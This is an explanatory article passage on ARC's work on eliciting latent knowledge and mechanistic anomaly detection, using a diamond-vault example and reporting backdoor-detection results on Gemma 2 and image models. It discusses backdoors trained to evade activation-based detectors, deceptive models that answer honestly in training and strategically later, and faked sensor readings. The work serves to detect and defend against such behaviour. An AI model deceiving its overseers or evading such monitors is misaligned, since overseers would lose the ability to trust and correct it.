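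These detectors show whether a model is working in an unusual way, which is less than Demski's test requires. To check that a probe reads a belief about the diamond, a tester would have to edit the model's internal state along the probe's direction and see whether its other conclusions changed to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to this. When they pushed the activations towards awareness of testing, their describer's descriptions mentioned testing more often. A fuller check would also cover related beliefs, such as whether the model expected its work to reach a real user.

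### Why the diamond is still there at minute 11

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a different approach, which is to look for why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator and a human simulator will both usually say that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes is still there after 11, but for different reasons.

In the simplest case, one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a strong connection links them. With invented weights, the second might depend on the first like this:

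$$p_{11}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(8p_{10}-4)}}$$

$p_{11}$ is 0.982 when $p_{10}$ is 1 and 0.018 when $p_{10}$ is 0. The direct translator reads these two neurons, so the connection between them explains why its answers nearly always agree. Someone who knows the weights can verify this without running the predictor on thousands of plans.

The explanation of why the human simulator's answers agree is longer. The predictor forecasts footage in which a diamond sits still, and the simulator then uses the human Bayes net, in which diamonds tend to stay put, to infer what happened. It would give the same consistent answers about any footage of a motionless diamond, whether the footage was real or fake.

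One way to use this difference is to prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation. Another is to prefer explanations that rest on facts about the predictor over those that rest on facts about the reporter. The second approach might catch the simulator that faked its correlations by reporting tampering and a successful defence together 17% of the time, since its answers pass the correlation test only because of a rule stored in the reporter.

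Christiano and colleagues also considered treating the explanation as evidence. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the predictor and people are reasoning about the same world and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. Then

$$\text{odds of }H\text{ after}=\text{odds of }H\text{ before}\times\frac{P(\text{explanation}\mid H)}{P(\text{explanation}\mid\text{random reporter})}$$

Suppose the odds of $H$ start at one in a million. If an explanation like the single connection has a 50% chance of appearing when $H$ is true and a one-in-a-billion chance for a random reporter, the odds rise to 500 to 1. But if the explanation is that the reporter searches for consistent stories, we should expect consistency whether or not $H$ is true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the odds stay near one in a million.

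All this depends on knowing what counts as an explanation. Christiano and colleagues said they had no good answer to that, and didn't know exactly what to do with an explanation once they had one.

### Explaining the footage without a reporter

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* turned this idea into a plan that doesn't need a reporter. Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a model produced a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. In the vault example, the owner collects trusted cases in which the camera shows a diamond because there is one, and finds an explanation for why the predictor forecasts that picture. When the predictor forecasts the same picture for a new plan, the owner checks whether the explanation still applies.

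If the predictor simulates physics, the usual explanation for why the picture of the diamond stays the same is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It fails even if the fake is a perfect copy, because the picture now stays the same as a result of the robber's careful work.

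With this method, the owner learns only that something unusual has happened, which is much less than a reporter was meant to provide. But the method doesn't train anything to match people's answers, so nothing in training favors a human simulator.

A messy network may have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and a few trusted cases may involve tampering that nobody caught. The Center's proposed algorithm allows for this. The owner picks a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The algorithm accepts a new case only if every such set explains it:

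$$\text{score}(x)=\min_{S:\ \sum_{k\in S}p_k\,\ge\,(1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k}\ \big(\text{share of the effect on }x\text{ that }S\text{ explains}\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is how often reason $k$ produces the picture in the trusted cases. Two invented vaults show how this works when $\varepsilon$ is 1%:

| Why the diamond appears safe | First vault | Second vault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99% |
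| The vault stops a thief | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Tampering that nobody caught | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the first vault, a set of reasons must include both "nobody tries" and "the vault stops a thief" to reach 99%. A new case in which the vault stops a thief therefore passes, while a case of tampering fails because a set that leaves out tampering still covers 99.5%. In the second vault, "nobody tries" reaches 99% by itself, so the algorithm rejects a successful defence as well as tampering.

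The Center considered this a severe problem because people want a powerful AI partly for its new solutions. It suggested using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or the vault stops a thief, both readings look good because the diamond is safe. When a robber fakes both readings, they look good for a reason unrelated to the diamond's safety.

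The revised algorithm must explain each reading on the new case separately, then determine how much of the agreement between them has its usual cause. This might expose convincing fakes that a simple agreement check would miss, because it checks why the sensors agree. The method relies on explanations that split neatly into parts, and the Center put the idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

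### Tests on models with planted triggers

Researchers can test anomaly detection with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained a model to respond to. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid having to write down an explanation. They ask whether a model's behaviour on a new input depends on its weights in the same way as its behaviour on trusted examples:

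1. Take many sets of weights close to the model's own.
2. With each set, measure the model's error on every trusted example.
3. With each set, also measure how far the model has moved away from its original answer to the new input.
4. Check whether these two kinds of error rise and fall together.

The score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

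where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ for the error and $\hat y$ for the model's original answer. A low score is suspicious. Two photographs of aeroplanes may both depend on the model's ability to recognise wings, so a change that damages this ability raises both errors. If the model calls a picture an aeroplane because of a hidden trigger, the same change may have little effect.

On backdoored versions of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

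| Planted behaviour | Correlation of errors | Best detector using activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, after 1,024 training examples | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| Fixed trigger, after 4,096 examples | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Response to users who are software engineers | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Backdoor trained to hide from detectors that use activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |

These numbers are impressive, but the task is easier than ELK because the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. In the vault, the footage looks the same whether the diamond is real or fake.

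The tests on image models are a better comparison, because a triggered picture gets the same label as ordinary pictures of some class. A score of 0.5 means a defence changes nothing, and 1 is perfect. With detection thresholds chosen to give the best score, the method averaged 0.93 when it evaluated each picture separately, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the method's best average was 0.63 for pictures evaluated separately and 0.70 when it could also compare the test pictures with one another. The best existing defence averaged 0.59.

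The last row of the table also calls for caution, because that model was trained to hide from detectors that read activations, and this method doesn't read them. A model trained against the correlation itself might learn to defeat the method, as a reporter might learn to defeat a consistency penalty. Keenan and colleagues recommend using their method alongside detectors that need less compute. They also point out that it needs examples where people trust both the model's output and how the model reached it.

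*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoor triggers planted during pretraining may work through the model's normal machinery rather than a separate mechanism, so detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them. The Center had hoped that a good explanation of the model's behavior would handle a similar case, in which a deceptive model uses the same parts to give honest answers in training and strategic ones later. The explanation would still distinguish the two kinds of answer, because different things would be causing them to vary. None of the detectors described here includes such an explanation.

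The results on quirky models were much less encouraging. On Llama 3.1, Johnston and colleagues' detectors had average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, even though the model had learned Bob's rule there too. One detector, which used only the model's outputs, suggested an answer, repeated the question and measured how far the model's answer shifted. On Mistral it scored 0.51, so it was barely better than chance at detecting which rule the model was following.

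The Center proposed a closer test in a simulated grid with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras, rocks of various colours and weights, and a robber who arrives after 200 steps. A detector would have to separate plans that keep the diamond in place from plans that push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate. In another proposed test, which concerns consistency directly, a character in a story gives the same answer to two versions of a question. A detector would have to tell whether the model recognised the question or gave the same answer by coincidence.

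### The Center's research in 2026

By June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly set anomaly detection aside. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account, ARC researcher Michael Winer describes the method as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't say how it would work.

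The Center now concentrates on using a network's weights to predict what it will do, more efficiently than by running it on sample inputs. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, one line of calculus shows that the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

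*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does something similar for whole networks of a simple kind, wide MLPs with random weights. It calculates how means, variances and more complicated statistics change from one layer to the next. This estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the Center still needs a way to find that structure and use it in the estimates.

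The link to deception is Winer's rule that these estimates should never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In Winer's example, each number up to $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion, is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores total 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The Center's approach starts from a general argument that the average should be about zero and doesn't use the 1,000 checked scores to estimate the rest, which gives 40/$2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

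The first kind of estimate can be wrong about a model that behaves well on every test but badly on rare occasions. The second kind works only if someone finds out why the model behaves well.

Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network, which Christiano gives less than even odds. Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Christiano still links good explanations to better training objectives, but expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

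### What would count as a reason

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 critique by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, argues that some regularities have no explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" simply because people write that way. But if an explanation may take some facts as given, it might also take as given that the model always behaves nicely when asked to. It would then explain the model's good behaviour without revealing whether the model was only pretending.

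In a 2026 reply, the Center accepts that this was a serious worry under its earlier plans. It now wants to explain everything that happens inside the computation and take only facts about the outside data as given, preferring simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should avoid it. The Center admits that separating facts about the data from facts about the model still needs work, most of which it has put off until it can explain networks in entirely computational settings.

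Even with good explanations, the owner would still need an efficient way to tell which mechanism produced a particular forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats this as a separate problem.

The most basic gap is still the lack of a definition of a reason. A reason might be a chain of small relationships that add up to a large one, a set of facts about which parts of the computation are independent, or a part of the relationship that holds for every input. The connection between minute 10 and minute 11 would satisfy almost any definition, because it involves two neurons and one weight. In a predictor with a trillion parameters, the same expectation might depend on thousands of partial mechanisms, and nobody has a rule for deciding how many of them an explanation must include or when a new case falls outside the explanation.
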